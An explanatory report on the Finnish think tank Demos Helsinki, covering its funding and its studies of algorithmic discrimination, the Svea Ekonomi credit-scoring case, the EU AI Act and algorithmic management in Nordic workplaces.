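# Demos Helsinki's work on AI and its governance

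## What Demos Helsinki is and how it came to work on AI

Demos Helsinki is a non-profit think tank in Finland, founded in 2005 by Roope Mokka and Aleksi Neuvonen. It has no ties to any political party. Its staff of about 70 study how governments, cities and companies can manage large social changes, and sell advice on the same questions. They work mostly on projects that outside clients and funders pay for. AI is one of their subjects, alongside public administration, sustainability, the built environment and the economy. The AI work that began in 2020 mostly concerns software used to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, who gets a benefit and who works which shift.

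### From city planning to algorithms

Demos Helsinki's first task was research for Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, on the future of public services and quality of life. According to its *About Us*, the early members were urbanists and democracy experts who worked on Finnish cities and neighbourhoods before the climate crisis led them to wider questions. In *The Finnish Think Tank Landscape*, Lotta Lounasmeri (2020) describes the British think tank Demos as the original sister organisation and reports Demos Helsinki's claim to have brought the think tank to Finland.

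That claim is slightly overstated. EVA, a pro-market forum funded by employers, dates from 1974, although Lounasmeri (2016) points out in *Think tank scene in Finland* that it only took up the label "think tank" in the 2000s. Both of her articles and Demos Helsinki itself give 2005 as the organisation's founding year. The directory On Think Tanks gives 2008, which looks like a plain error; the same entry misspells Mokka's name.

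Finland's basic income experiment brought Demos Helsinki attention abroad. In the mid-2010s the organisation worked with the prime minister's office on making policy through trials, in which the state tests a measure on a limited group and looks at the results before changing the law for everyone. Basic income became the best-known trial. In 2017 and 2018 Kela, the national social insurance institution, paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. Demos Helsinki helped prepare the trial. Much of its later AI work also has a public body as its client or audience and examines how the state makes decisions.

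Demos Helsinki concentrates on five areas: technology, governance, infrastructure, agency and the economy. One question it asks is how to understand technology in a way that would not reinforce existing power structures, and what policy would follow. This starting point is political, so readers can expect studies of rights, institutions and bargaining power, with little on what AI models can do. The AI work began in 2020 with a government study of algorithmic discrimination. It continued with studies for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a social-democratic policy foundation in Brussels, and then with a 2026 study of automated systems in Nordic public agencies.

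### Who owns it and who pays

The employees own Demos Helsinki through an association, Demos ry. They hold the highest power at its annual meeting, where they choose the board, which currently consists of employees. All profit goes back into the work. This arrangement means that no shareholder or large donor can give orders, but also that those who govern the organisation depend on its next contract for their salaries.

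Demos Helsinki's Managing Director is Katri Sarkia, a former civil servant with experience in the Finnish government, the UN and the EU (Demos Helsinki, *Katri Sarkia*). Her deputy, Mikko Annala, is a former interim chief executive (Creative Bureaucracy Festival, *Mikko Annala*, 2026), which may be why On Think Tanks lists them as joint leaders for 2025.

Few budget figures are available, and most come from job advertisements. An undated one, Demos Helsinki's *Chief Financial Officer (CFO)*, gives 60 people, more than 100 projects a year and a revenue forecast of roughly €5 million. Another, Demos Helsinki's *Communication Lead*, with a closing date in May 2026, gives over 70 people and over €5 million, though another passage gives more than 80 people and more than 80 projects. *Demos Helsinki Oy*, a page on the company-data site JobCrawls, lists revenue of €4.3 million and a profit of €651,000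 for 2024. The business number on that page differs from the one on a public contract that Demos Helsinki won in 2023, so the figures may cover only one company in the group. Lounasmeri found two bodies, a consultancy and a non-profit subsidiary for academic research.

Dividing €5 million by 100 projects gives about €50,000 per project per year. This average is crude, since a research project can run for years and a consulting job for weeks. Still, most of the projects are small, and their budgets limit how many officials a researcher can interview or how long anyone can watch a system in use.

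The 2023 contract shows how much control a client can have over a consulting job. Sitra wanted outside experts for a project on the possible futures of the economy. It wrote the task description, invited bids and judged them 60 per cent on quality and 40 per cent on price. Demos Helsinki won against four other bidders with a price of €60,000, according to TED's *Finland-Helsinki* (2023), a notice in the EU's procurement journal. Demos Helsinki had to produce a plan first, and Sitra had to approve it before the workshops, an optional second phase, could begin.

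Research grants give applicants more freedom. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, a funder announces a theme, and groups of universities, companies and institutes compete with proposals in which they choose the method and much of the question. A policy foundation such as FEPS falls somewhere between Sitra and a research council, because it wants a sound study on a subject that serves its political programme.

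Demos Helsinki bases its claim to independence on this mixture. In an older version of its *About us*, it contrasts itself with "many think tanks" because it lives on projects and has no political affiliation. Comparison with other Finnish think tanks gives this argument some support. Finnish parties have their own think tanks, and the Ministry of Education and Culture divides about €600,000 a year among them according to election results. Lounasmeri found that the National Coalition Party's think tank drew 79 per cent of its 2015 budget from the state. The think tank EVA depends on employers. Demos Helsinki has hundreds of partners and can carry on if it loses any one of them.

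The worry comes from the same facts, because many of those partners are public bodies, and Demos Helsinki told Lounasmeri's interviewers that provocative statements don't fit well with trying to join public-sector projects. She found the same caution at most of the think tanks she studied. The exceptions were mainly EVA and Libera, which have private funding. Her evidence is limited to the think tanks' websites and seven interviews, which master's students conducted in early 2016. But the admission was against Demos Helsinki's own interest, which makes it easier to believe, and the organisation still has the same incentive to be cautious.

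Clients are more likely to influence what Demos Helsinki studies and how sharply it words its conclusions than to dictate its findings, and nothing here suggests that a client has dictated one. A ministry that pays for a study of discrimination by algorithms will probably get a fair account of the risk and a list of feasible reforms. It is less likely to get a study of whether it should drop its own system, unless it asks for one. Each study's funder should therefore be named alongside its results.

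Influence is harder to judge. Demos Helsinki told the interviewers that it works mainly by making new concepts popular, and that it had steered the funding of government institutions in new directions. Lounasmeri found these claims believable but difficult to verify. Press coverage gives a rough measure of visibility. Between 2014 and 2018, the largest Finnish daily, *Helsingin Sanomat*, mentioned Demos 67 times and EVA 203 times.

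### The people behind the AI work

Most of the staff who work on AI are social scientists and policy specialists. Those profiled in Demos Helsinki's *AI* include Johannes Mikkonen, who advises on technology policy and has worked with ministries and prime ministers' offices, and Anna Björk, a political scientist who studies EU digital policy and what citizens and states owe each other. Rita Latikka is a social psychologist interested in how people accept new technologies. Two colleagues, Sawsan Abdulbari and Linda Marin, have technical backgrounds. Abdulbari's interests range from data science to generative AI, and Marin builds models and automates routine tasks.

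Atte Ojanen connects this group to European research funding. As research manager, he coordinates Demos Helsinki's part in Horizon Europe and other joint projects, in which a consortium of partners divides the work. In one project, Demos Helsinki and nine technology organisations aim to make industrial robots that work with people cheaper and easier to adopt. Another, FORSEE, examines what success in European AI policy would mean. A think tank can offer engineers and university departments knowledge of how a technology affects the people around it, and practice in turning results into advice that officials can use.

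Ojanen is also writing a doctorate at the University of Turku on democratic long-term governance, with AI as one of its cases, according to the University of Turku's *Atte Ojanen*. The topic raises an old problem in political theory. Elected governments answer to today's voters every few years, while the harm from a technology or a warming climate may arrive decades later and fall on people who cannot vote yet. Letting experts decide would give more weight to the long term but weaken democratic control. Ojanen works on democratic innovations, including deliberative democracy. In its best-known form, organisers choose a group of citizens by lot, give them time, evidence and access to specialists, and ask them for a recommendation. The usual objection is that such panels only advise, so a government can ignore them. Ojanen has also written on climate and AI risks (2024) and on the EU's AI law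 (2025).

This is as close as the organisation's visible work comes to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning cases in which a very capable system escapes human control or helps someone kill on a large scale. The commentary, publications and projects on its AI page deal with discrimination, robots, software that manages workers, automation in public agencies and democratic governance, and no title is about catastrophic risk. The page is a selection, so a smaller piece on the subject may exist elsewhere.

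### Automated decisions, rules and learning

A few terms recur in all of these studies, and a city's parking permits can illustrate them.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, with or without AI, to make all or part of a decision about a person. A city uses ADM if its software grants permits without a clerk, or if the software only checks the applicant's address and a clerk does the rest.

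This kind of software is usually a rule-based system, which applies conditions written by people, such as "grant the permit if the applicant lives in the zone and owns the car". Anyone who can read the rules can work out why an application failed. Mistakes come from badly drafted rules, coding errors or wrong data, such as an address register that is a month out of date.

With machine learning, developers give the software past cases, and it adjusts itself until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. To catch permit fraud, the city could train a model on ten years of inspections and use it to give each new application a risk score. Nobody wrote the rule behind the score, and often nobody can state it. If inspectors used to visit one district more than the others, more of the recorded fraud comes from there, and the model will tend to give honest residents of that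 district higher scores too.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to weigh the circumstances of a case. For example, a woman who lives outside the parking zone but spends every night there looking after her father doesn't meet the written criteria for a permit. A clerk with discretion can give her one anyway, while a rule-based system can do so only if somebody anticipated carers and wrote in an exception. A learning system might learn that clerks used to approve people like her, but it would be repeating old decisions, and nobody would weigh her reasons.

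Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor, correct and overrule a system. In the parking office, this could be a clerk who reviews refusals and can reverse them, plus a manager who checks every month which groups the system turns down. Both need time and authority to do this. A clerk who has to confirm 300 refusals in a morning, with only a score to go on, can check very little.

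### What the EU AI Act asks of public bodies

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. It bans a few practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The next tier down, high-risk uses, covers much of what public bodies might do with AI, including decisions on benefits, asylum claims, school admission and recruitment.

A public body that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people with authority in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs and register its use in an EU database. It must tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Before first use, it must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

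The bans have applied to both public bodies and private companies since February 2025. Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes were due to start in August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to start that month too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and recruitment. The 2024 timetable is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether those duties apply to an agency yet.

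The AI Act also leaves a gap that matters for public administration, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The parking office could use such software to decide every permit application, refuse the carer, and owe her nothing under the Act. She would have to rely on data protection law and the national law on how authorities make decisions.

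## 2020 to 2022: discrimination by algorithms and Finland's national AI programme

On 13 November 2020 Finland's Minister of Economic Affairs, Mika Lintilä, appointed a steering group under Jussi Herlin to prepare an action plan for AI in industry. The resulting programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, was part of the country's recovery strategy after the COVID-19 pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 First interim report* (2021), by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, also gives a longer-standing reason for the programme, Finland's relatively low digital investment. The programme mainly targeted small and medium-sized manufacturers and aimed to make Finland one of the winners of the "twin transition" by 2030, in which industry would digitalise and become greener at the same time.

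Demos Helsinki supported and facilitated the programme's thematic working groups and helped to turn their results into action points. The second interim report (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland, 2021) and the English final report (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland, 2022) list it as an author with those groups, while the first interim report names only the steering group. Demos Helsinki therefore ran discussions and helped to write them up, but should not be credited with the national strategy. Finland's later digital roadmap builds on the programme, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, though the roadmap does not treat AI as a separate topic.

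### The Avoiding AI Biases project

While the ministry was trying to get companies to use more AI, another part of the government was paying Demos Helsinki to study the harm AI could do. Demos Helsinki led the project, Avoiding AI Biases, from spring 2021 to summer 2022, with the University of Turku and the University of Tampere as partners. The project received €148,800 from VN TEAS, the scheme through which the Finnish government commissions research to support its decisions.

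The government programme of the time had already noted the risk of discriminatory AI and the need for guidelines. According to Demos Helsinki's *Avoiding AI biases*, the project's main goal was a method for assessing AI systems that would help authorities follow Finland's Non-Discrimination Act, which forbids discrimination and obliges authorities to promote equality. The client had therefore already chosen the type of product, and the researchers had to decide what it should contain.

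In spring and summer 2021, the Turku researchers first interviewed public authorities, as well as organisations in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where they expected the risk of discrimination to be greatest. They asked how each organisation designed and tested its AI, what it knew about non-discrimination, and whether it had an established way to check for discriminatory effects. The Tampere researchers then led an analysis of the risks and of existing methods for finding them. The partners used this work to develop the assessment framework and policy recommendations.

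Demos Helsinki's *Policies against algorithmic discrimination still lacking* reported the first findings in September 2021. Public bodies were still piloting AI and might continue for another two to four years. Every organisation could name something it did about discrimination, but for many this meant general discussion and training. Few used checklists or assessment frameworks consistently. Organisations regularly worked with the Data Protection Ombudsman on privacy but had no similar arrangement with the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who would have needed more resources to do this. The researchers also worried about AI bought on the global market, because buyers often cannot see how such systems work.

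These findings come from the organisations' own accounts. People tend to describe their employer's precautions generously, so the shortage of tools was probably at least as bad as reported. The finding that AI was rare is limited by the project's focus on machine learning. Finnish authorities had long used other software to handle large numbers of decisions in fields such as migration, policing and employment, so the project covered little of the automation that Finns were most likely to meet. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, points out that rule-based systems can also discriminate, for example by putting people in the wrong category.

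### How a neutral variable can discriminate

The main concerns in the finished study were indirect and intersectional discrimination. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) explains the legal distinctions under British law, which closely resembles EU and Finnish law on this point.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, whether or not the motive is hostile. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. British law has no such defence for direct discrimination. Intersectional discrimination involves a combination of traits. For example, a system could treat women and immigrants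 acceptably on average and still disadvantage immigrant women.

A proxy is a variable that stands in for the trait. Suppose a lender deletes language from its scoring model but keeps the applicant's district. On the coast, 80 of 100 applicants speak Swedish, compared with 5 of 100 inland, and the rest speak Finnish. If the lender takes ten points off every inland applicant, Finnish speakers lose 8.3 points on average (95 of the 115 live inland) and Swedish speakers lose 0.6 (5 of 85). The model produces this large gap between the two groups even though language is not one of its inputs.

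Some proxies match the trait so exactly that the law treats their use as direct discrimination. British courts ruled this way on a rule tied to the state retirement age when that age differed for men and women. Looser proxies, like the district, usually raise a question of indirect discrimination, and the answer depends on what the proxy is used for. Sargeant and Magnusson accept postcodes in flood insurance, where they give information about the land, but not in university admissions, where they are irrelevant to a candidate's merit.

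The simplest statistical test for discrimination, statistical parity, requires the same average prediction for every group. A stricter test, conditional statistical parity, compares only people with the same legitimate factors, such as income and debt. If *ŷ* is the predicted score, *g* the protected group and *l* the legitimate factors, the condition is E[*ŷ* | *l*, *g*] = E[*ŷ* | *l*]. In words, once the lender knows someone's income and debts, knowing their group should not change the score it expects. Sargeant and Magnusson add a test that checks whether the model's errors are greater for one group among people with the same legitimate factors. Unlike a gap in scores, which may reflect a real difference in risk, a gap in errors means that the model is misjudging one group more than another.

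### The credit-scoring decision of 2018

Finland already had a well-documented case when the project began. Ruckenstein and Velkova (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, describe how a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, who lived in a sparsely populated rural area, applied for credit in July 2015 to buy building materials online. The credit company, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give a reason, and then that it had based the decision on a statistical score.

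The applicant had no payment defaults on record, so the score was based on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The system calculated how common bad credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company had not asked about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

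The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for over a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In April 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

The company had argued that the law required it to check creditworthiness and that its method was proportionate. The tribunal accepted the aim but not the method. It held that a creditworthiness check has to examine the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely on how other people with similar traits have behaved. It found that using age might be acceptable for young applicants with little credit history, but not in this case, and that scoring by language would in practice separate people along ethnic lines. The company had no evidence that where people lived showed whether they could repay.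 It also could not use sex, even though men did default more often, because the law already barred sex as a risk factor in financial services.

### The framework, stage by stage

Demos Helsinki published the assessment framework in August 2022. It is a self-assessment for officials planning, buying or introducing an AI system, and developers can also use it. According to the OECD's *Assessment framework for non-discriminatory AI systems*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, the framework has questions about bias for the design, development and deployment stages. The answers produce a risk score. Users can adapt the questions, since the risks depend on what the system is for.

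The Svea case ended four years before the framework came out, but it is a good test of the framework if we imagine a public lender planning the same scoring system.

At the design stage, the officials have to state the system's objective, why they want it, whether it is necessary, and how it might affect equality. The objective is to predict whether an applicant will repay, which the tribunal considered legitimate. The reason is speed, because customers apply at an online checkout, where detailed enquiries are difficult. Necessity is the hardest to justify, because the lender would learn more about an applicant from a few questions about income and debt than from his neighbours' payment records. Officials who answered honestly would change the plan at this stage, before anyone had built or bought the system.

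Development covers the data, training the model and validating it, which means testing whether it works as intended. The lender has default rates by sex, age, language and area, but no incomes. A model trained on this data can only repeat the differences between groups. To validate it, the lender should compare the scores of men and women with similar incomes and debts, which it must first collect. If it drops language but keeps area, it also has to check whether area reproduces the gap between language groups.

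An agency that buys a finished system needs the same answers from its supplier, preferably before signing the contract. The Svea case may have involved this problem too. Ruckenstein and Velkova attribute the score to an outside provider, but Sargeant and Magnusson describe the scoring system as internal.

Once a system is deployed, it also needs human oversight, transparency and monitoring of its effects on equality. The public lender would need to explain refusals, let an employee reconsider them using the applicant's actual finances, and regularly compare refusal rates between groups. Otherwise, uncovering discrimination would depend on an unusually persistent applicant. The man who complained about Svea Ekonomi waited almost three years for a ruling.

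### What a self-assessment can miss

Svea Ekonomi was an easy case in one respect, because sex and language were openly part of the formula. Discrimination is harder to find when the system relies on proxies and the agency has no record of the trait. A lender will usually know an applicant's age and sex, but is much less likely to know about ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. Without this information, it cannot compare refusal rates for those groups. Xenidis counts restrictions on collecting and processing data among the obstacles to enforcing discrimination law.

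Demos Helsinki's *AI governance to avoid bias and discrimination* (2021) argues that bias does not lie only in data, so governance has to go beyond mathematical models of fairness. It calls for attention to whose values a system embeds and who profits from it, and for public deliberation and participatory design. Officials can do much of this without knowing anyone's ethnicity. They can ask whether they need the system, whether each variable has a sensible connection to the decision, and what the people likely to be affected think. The tribunal rejected the use of place of residence on similar grounds, because the company could not show that it was relevant.

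Consultation works well against a badly conceived system but much less well against a hidden proxy for a protected trait. In a learning system, each variable can look reasonable while the combination disadvantages a minority. Tulonen, in a University of Turku thesis on AI and administrative decisions, sees a particular risk of indirect discrimination because AI combines information in new ways and is partly opaque. Consultation can give officials a reason to suspect such a problem, but measuring it requires comparing outcomes, with data on the trait for at least a sample of applicants.

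A self-assessment also depends on the people who fill it in. They may want the system adopted, so a low risk score could reflect optimistic answers rather than a low risk. Even so, a list of specific questions improved on the general training that many organisations had relied on in 2021.

### Use of the framework since 2022

Alongside the framework, Demos Helsinki recommended more public awareness of algorithmic discrimination, more cooperation between those who develop and oversee AI, and proactive regulation and tools to promote equality. There is little sign that the framework was used routinely. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for it, but this is weak evidence because agencies have little reason to report to a catalogue. Stronger evidence comes from Xenidis's 2025 report, which includes a Finnish summary that draws on work by Emeline Banzuzi, a consultant to the Council of Europe.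 The summary describes the 2022 framework as an existing tool and finds that authorities still do not systematically assess how their AI and other automated systems affect equality, although the law requires them to.

The summary recommends a standard method for all public authorities, with published results and the participation of equality bodies, civil society and affected groups. So by the end of 2025 Finland had neither made the framework standard nor replaced it with another common method. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman had asked for a systematic method in her office's proposals for the 2023–2027 government programme. Her office cooperated on the Council of Europe report, which also recommends more money for equality bodies, so the office had an interest in the outcome. But the 2021 interviews had already found the same lack of tools and resources.

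The forecast of a long pilot stage held up well. Xenidis's Finnish summary, based on interviews from late 2024 and early 2025, still describes AI use in public administration as limited and mostly involving generative tools such as Microsoft Copilot for drafting and notes. The slow uptake gave Finnish authorities the time to prepare that the researchers had hoped for, but the authorities apparently made little use of it.

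Shrishak and Pénicaud have written European guidelines on AI and discrimination for equality bodies, *Tekoälyä ja algoritmiperusteista syrjintää koskevat eurooppalaiset suuntaviivat*, with the Finnish Ombudsman's office as a partner. The EU AI Act also lets designated rights authorities demand documents on high-risk systems and request tests. It is less clear how public bodies should carry out the Act's fundamental rights assessments. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) points to significant gaps between the theory and the available methods, so a detailed questionnaire like the Finnish one could still be useful.

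Xenidis also points out that the Act leaves unclear which kinds of bias suppliers must test for. EU directives protect six grounds: sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. National laws can protect more. A supplier that tested for only those six could sell a scoring system in Finland without checking it for bias based on mother tongue or place of residence, two of the four traits that led to the man being refused a loan.

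## 2023 to 2026: algorithms and robots at work

In March 2023 FEPS and a group of Nordic partners launched the FEPS-Nordic Digital Programme, a series of studies on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or direct work. Taxi and delivery apps made the practice well known, but much of the research concerns ordinary employers such as shops, warehouses and bus companies. Demos Helsinki contributed the interview study of Finland.

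FEPS's *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024) gives an overview of the interview studies. Its partners come from the labour movement and social-democratic politics, and none is an employers' organisation. They include the think tanks Tiden in Sweden, Agenda in Norway and Cevea in Denmark, Finland's Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, and SAMAK, the cooperation committee of the Nordic labour movement. Nordic trade unions supported the programme, and the European Parliament helped pay for the Finnish study. As in Demos Helsinki's other work, clients shaped the questions, so the researchers mostly asked how the software affects employees and what unions can do about it.

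### One shift in a supermarket

The example here is a hypothetical shop assistant in a large Finnish supermarket. Her shift combines practices that *Algorithmic management and workplace digitalisation in Finland* (Cox and Anttila, 2024) describes at different employers, so a single shop may not use all of them.

The planning starts weeks earlier. The tills record what each customer bought, when, how long the sale took and who was serving. Scheduling software uses these records to predict how busy the store will be, and recommends how many people should work and how many tills to open. A manager usually makes the final changes to the rota. The assistant sees her hours in an app on her own phone. If they are too few to live on, she keeps checking the app in the evening for extra shifts.

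On the day, she opens the staff door with a personal key fob that records her arrival. One employer also made staff clock in and out for coffee breaks. She signs in to a till under her own name and later counts stock with a handheld device that updates the store's inventory. All this adds to the data the employer can use to plan later shifts.

The software also needs a standard time for each task. If it allows 30 seconds per item, putting 120 items on the shelves should take one hour. That may be right for packets of minced beef, but if toothbrushes take a worker 45 seconds each, the job lasts 90 minutes. Next week's rota will again leave the store half an hour short. If managers also use the standard time to judge the worker, she will look slow. Managers at one warehouse in the study did intervene over missed speed targets. A supermarket's union representative asked for separate timings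 for different products, but the employer didn't have them and ended the conversation.

Only part of this is algorithmic management in the strict sense. The scheduling software recommends decisions about staff, while key fobs and cameras only record what staff do. Cox and Anttila studied both because the software depends on the records and workers often couldn't tell the systems apart. This is a sensible way to study working conditions, but many of the complaints they heard were about cameras and location tracking, and would apply even if no software made any decisions.

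### Ten interviews in Finland

Johannes Anttila is a senior expert at Demos Helsinki. He and Theo Cox based their study on interviews with ten people, five in transport and logistics and five in retail. Three were union experts, six were union representatives at workplaces, one was a bus driver, and none were managers. The team found them through its own networks and then through suggestions from earlier interviewees. All ten had some connection to a union because the team worked closely with unions on the research.

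Cox and Anttila call the study preliminary and don't claim that it represents all workplaces. Its ten interviews can show how a system goes wrong, but they aren't enough to establish how often that happens.

The best-supported finding is that the software lacked knowledge that experienced workers had. According to a union representative, waste collectors used to follow written routes and could skip a bin they knew would be empty. Now GPS tracks them, and a driver who marks the bin as checked from 300 metres away gets told off, so he has to drive up and shake it. The representative also complained that engineers planned the routes without allowing for the Finnish winter.

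A retail employer had a similar problem when it tried following its scheduling software's recommendations without changes. This caused chaos because the software relied on till records, which don't show spills or other work away from the tills. Managers went back to correcting the rota by hand, although they still wanted to add more data and use the system more widely. These accounts are believable despite the one-sided sample, because the interviewees could explain why the systems failed and because the retailer partly reversed course.

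Another finding is that some work had moved to lower-level workers. The waste representative said that a driver now does the work of almost three people, because drivers also handle tasks such as routing. Workers who were good with computers taught their colleagues, usually without extra pay. Two retail interviewees suspected that the scheduling software produced shorter, more scattered shifts, but had no concrete evidence. Comparing rotas from before and after the software arrived would be a better test.

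Workers' reactions to tracking varied widely. At one bus company, drivers compared their driving data in friendly competitions and tried to save fuel. The company had discussed the system openly with union representatives and given staff the shared goal of winning city contracts. The bus driver in the sample, by contrast, said that when a tracking system arrived, it felt as if the employer was "pressing the boot on us". Some workers had used tracking data to defend themselves against accusations of speeding or lateness.

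Cox and Anttila conclude that trust was arguably the most important influence on how workers experienced the technology. However, the favourable account of the bus company came from a union expert rather than its drivers. Trust is also hard to separate from how an employer uses the data, since workers have good reason to distrust an employer that times their coffee breaks. Trust can make people less watchful, too. One retail worker was relaxed about data collection because they trusted their employer more than Facebook.

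Finland's Co-operation Act gave workers a formal way to object by requiring companies with at least 20 employees to negotiate with staff representatives over significant changes, including new technology. One interviewee reported that a union had used the act successfully against performance-based pay run by an algorithm. Others said that employers often presented a new system as too small a change to need negotiation. One representative learned only later that the employer had counted what seemed like a chat over coffee as the negotiation.

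### What the study recommends

Cox and Anttila want the law to require regular audits, in which employers would report what systems they use, what data they collect and what effects they have seen. Unions could review the results and ask for an independent evaluation, paid for partly or fully by the employer. Employers would also have to show that a person had a real part in decisions that use an algorithm's output. Cox and Anttila concede that recording the reasons for every decision could be a heavy burden, and suggest as a possible compromise that a company should be able to justify such a decision in human terms if asked.

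They also want to extend legal protection to semi-automated decisions, such as a rota that software proposes and a manager signs. EU data protection law has special safeguards for fully automated decisions, so an employer might avoid those safeguards by adding a signature. Another proposal would let unions bring class actions. At the time, Finnish law allowed these only for consumers, with the Consumer Ombudsman bringing the case.

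For unions, the recommendations include appointing data representatives, as Norwegian unions have done, and pushing for explicit terms on algorithms in collective agreements. The interviews support these ideas best, because several interviewees said they had never really thought about the technology before, and each workplace's response depended heavily on the skills of its union representative. Representatives who don't know what to look for would also get little use from an audit. The case for new duties on every employer is weaker, because ten interviews can't show that the problems are common enough to justify the cost.

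### The survey of 6,000 union members

A survey from the same programme gives a better idea of how common algorithmic management is. FEPS and Nordic think tanks surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. *Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024) reports that 76 per cent of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. Magnus Thorn Jensen, the lead author, and Nørgaard both work at Cevea.

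The 76 per cent comes from sectors where one would expect a lot of monitoring, so it is not an estimate for all Nordic workers. It includes both workers whose software only assigns shifts and workers whose software also times every task and rates the results. The Finnish part of the survey used an index of several practices and found more algorithmic management in Finland than in the other three countries. That ranking could partly reflect who answered, since the Swedish report covers warehouse workers and the Danish one also includes customer service, telemarketing and citizen services.

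Workers with more algorithmic management reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. They also reported less trust between staff and managers. Jensen and Nørgaard describe these as consequences of the software, but the survey can't show that the software caused them. A warehouse that loses a big customer, for example, might cut its staff and install software to speed up the remaining workers. Those workers would report both more monitoring and more stress, even if the staff cuts caused all of the stress. Managers who already distrust their staff may also be quicker to buy monitoring tools, in which case the distrust came before the software.

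Self-reporting adds a further problem. Asking people about stress is reasonable because stress is a feeling, but workers who are unhappy with their employer may answer every question more negatively, including those about monitoring. This would create a link between reported monitoring and reported stress even if the software had no effect.

It is harder to say which way surveying union members biases the results. Members may have better protection than other workers, which would make the effects look too small. But people with complaints may be more likely to join a union or answer its survey, which would make the effects look too large. Union membership is high in the Nordic countries, so members there differ less from other workers than members do in most of the world.

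The negative effects were much smaller where employees had more influence and managers were open about their decisions. In Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence how it used algorithms. The smaller effects at more open workplaces fit the bus company in the interview study, but this finding has the same weakness as the main result, because employers who listen to their staff probably also treat them better in other ways. A stronger study would follow the same workers before and after a system arrives, ideally at a company that introduces it at some sites earlier than at others.

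Unlike the survey, the interviews give the order of events. A retail representative said that trust broke down after the employer began timing coffee breaks. Together, the two studies make it likely that intrusive monitoring harms some workers, but they don't show how large the effect is.

### Legislation or collective agreements

Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk of FEPS, who co-wrote the survey report, argued that its results supported legal limits and perhaps a new EU directive. He saw a precedent in the EU's directive on platform work. In its October 2024 overview, FEPS also called for stronger legal safeguards, more transparency and a larger role for unions across the EU.

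For the Swedish interview study, researchers spoke to five full-time union employees and 16 workers or union representatives. They found that Swedish unions were hesitant about EU laws on algorithmic management because they preferred to settle such matters through collective agreements. These agreements let people who know the work negotiate details that an EU law is unlikely to cover, such as how long it should take to shelve a product.

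But the Finnish interviews show that bargaining only works if the union knows a system exists and the employer accepts that it is important enough to discuss. A law that required employers to disclose their systems but left the terms of use to negotiation would address much of the Swedish concern.

In 2025 and 2026 the programme widened its focus to decision-making, worker productivity and public agencies, which Demos Helsinki examined in a separate study. FEPS's Danish study of productivity, *Beyond the promise of AI, productivity and the future of work*, appeared in October 2026. Denmark has the EU's highest rate of AI use at work, yet the researchers found no robust evidence of significant effects on wages, employment or working hours. They expect productivity gains to arrive gradually. Younger, better-educated and better-paid workers were more likely to use AI, which could widen inequalities.

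This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because a waste collector can have the same pay and hours as before and still lose the freedom to skip an empty bin. But it suggests that, in Denmark at least, the case for regulating workplace AI can't yet be based on measured job losses.

Finnish unions have taken a similar line. On 19 November 2026 Jarkko Eloranta, who chairs the union confederation SAK, told its council that he did not expect work to disappear on a large scale, though AI would change many jobs. According to Demokraatti's *SAK:n Eloranta* (2026), he wanted a fair and safe transition for workers and said that employers must not hand over their responsibilities to machines or software. Cox and Anttila had warned of the same thing, using the term "agency laundering" for presenting a human decision as a system's neutral output.

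### Robots and the 2027 election

Demos Helsinki also works on machines that share a physical space with people. In the joint European project on industrial robots, it and its partners focus on healthcare, manufacturing and intralogistics (moving goods within a site).

Its Robotics Scenarios 2040, published in 2026, covers Finnish working life more broadly, as robots spread from factories into care, services, construction and logistics. Demos Helsinki's *Technology* presents the result as four possible futures, seven recommendations the project's partners agreed on, and seven claims they could not agree on. The recommendations are for the government that takes office after the 2027 parliamentary election, and the claims are for politicians and the public to debate.

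A scenario describes one possible future, rather than forecasting what will happen, and helps people test choices. For example, a government considering a subsidy for care robots could ask whether the money would be well spent if the robots work well, and if they stay expensive and unreliable. If the subsidy only makes sense in the first case, the government might start with a small trial.

Demos Helsinki had already used the method on working life in its *work2040 scenarios* (2017). Its partners were the innovation fund Sitra, the pension insurer Varma, the IT company Tieto, the Finnish Tax Administration and Trade Union Pro, and each looked at the future of work from its own point of view. The workshops showed that participants could easily imagine a desirable future, but that the path to it was not necessarily smooth. Demos Helsinki wanted the scenarios to reveal the side effects of decisions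 made in the following few years.

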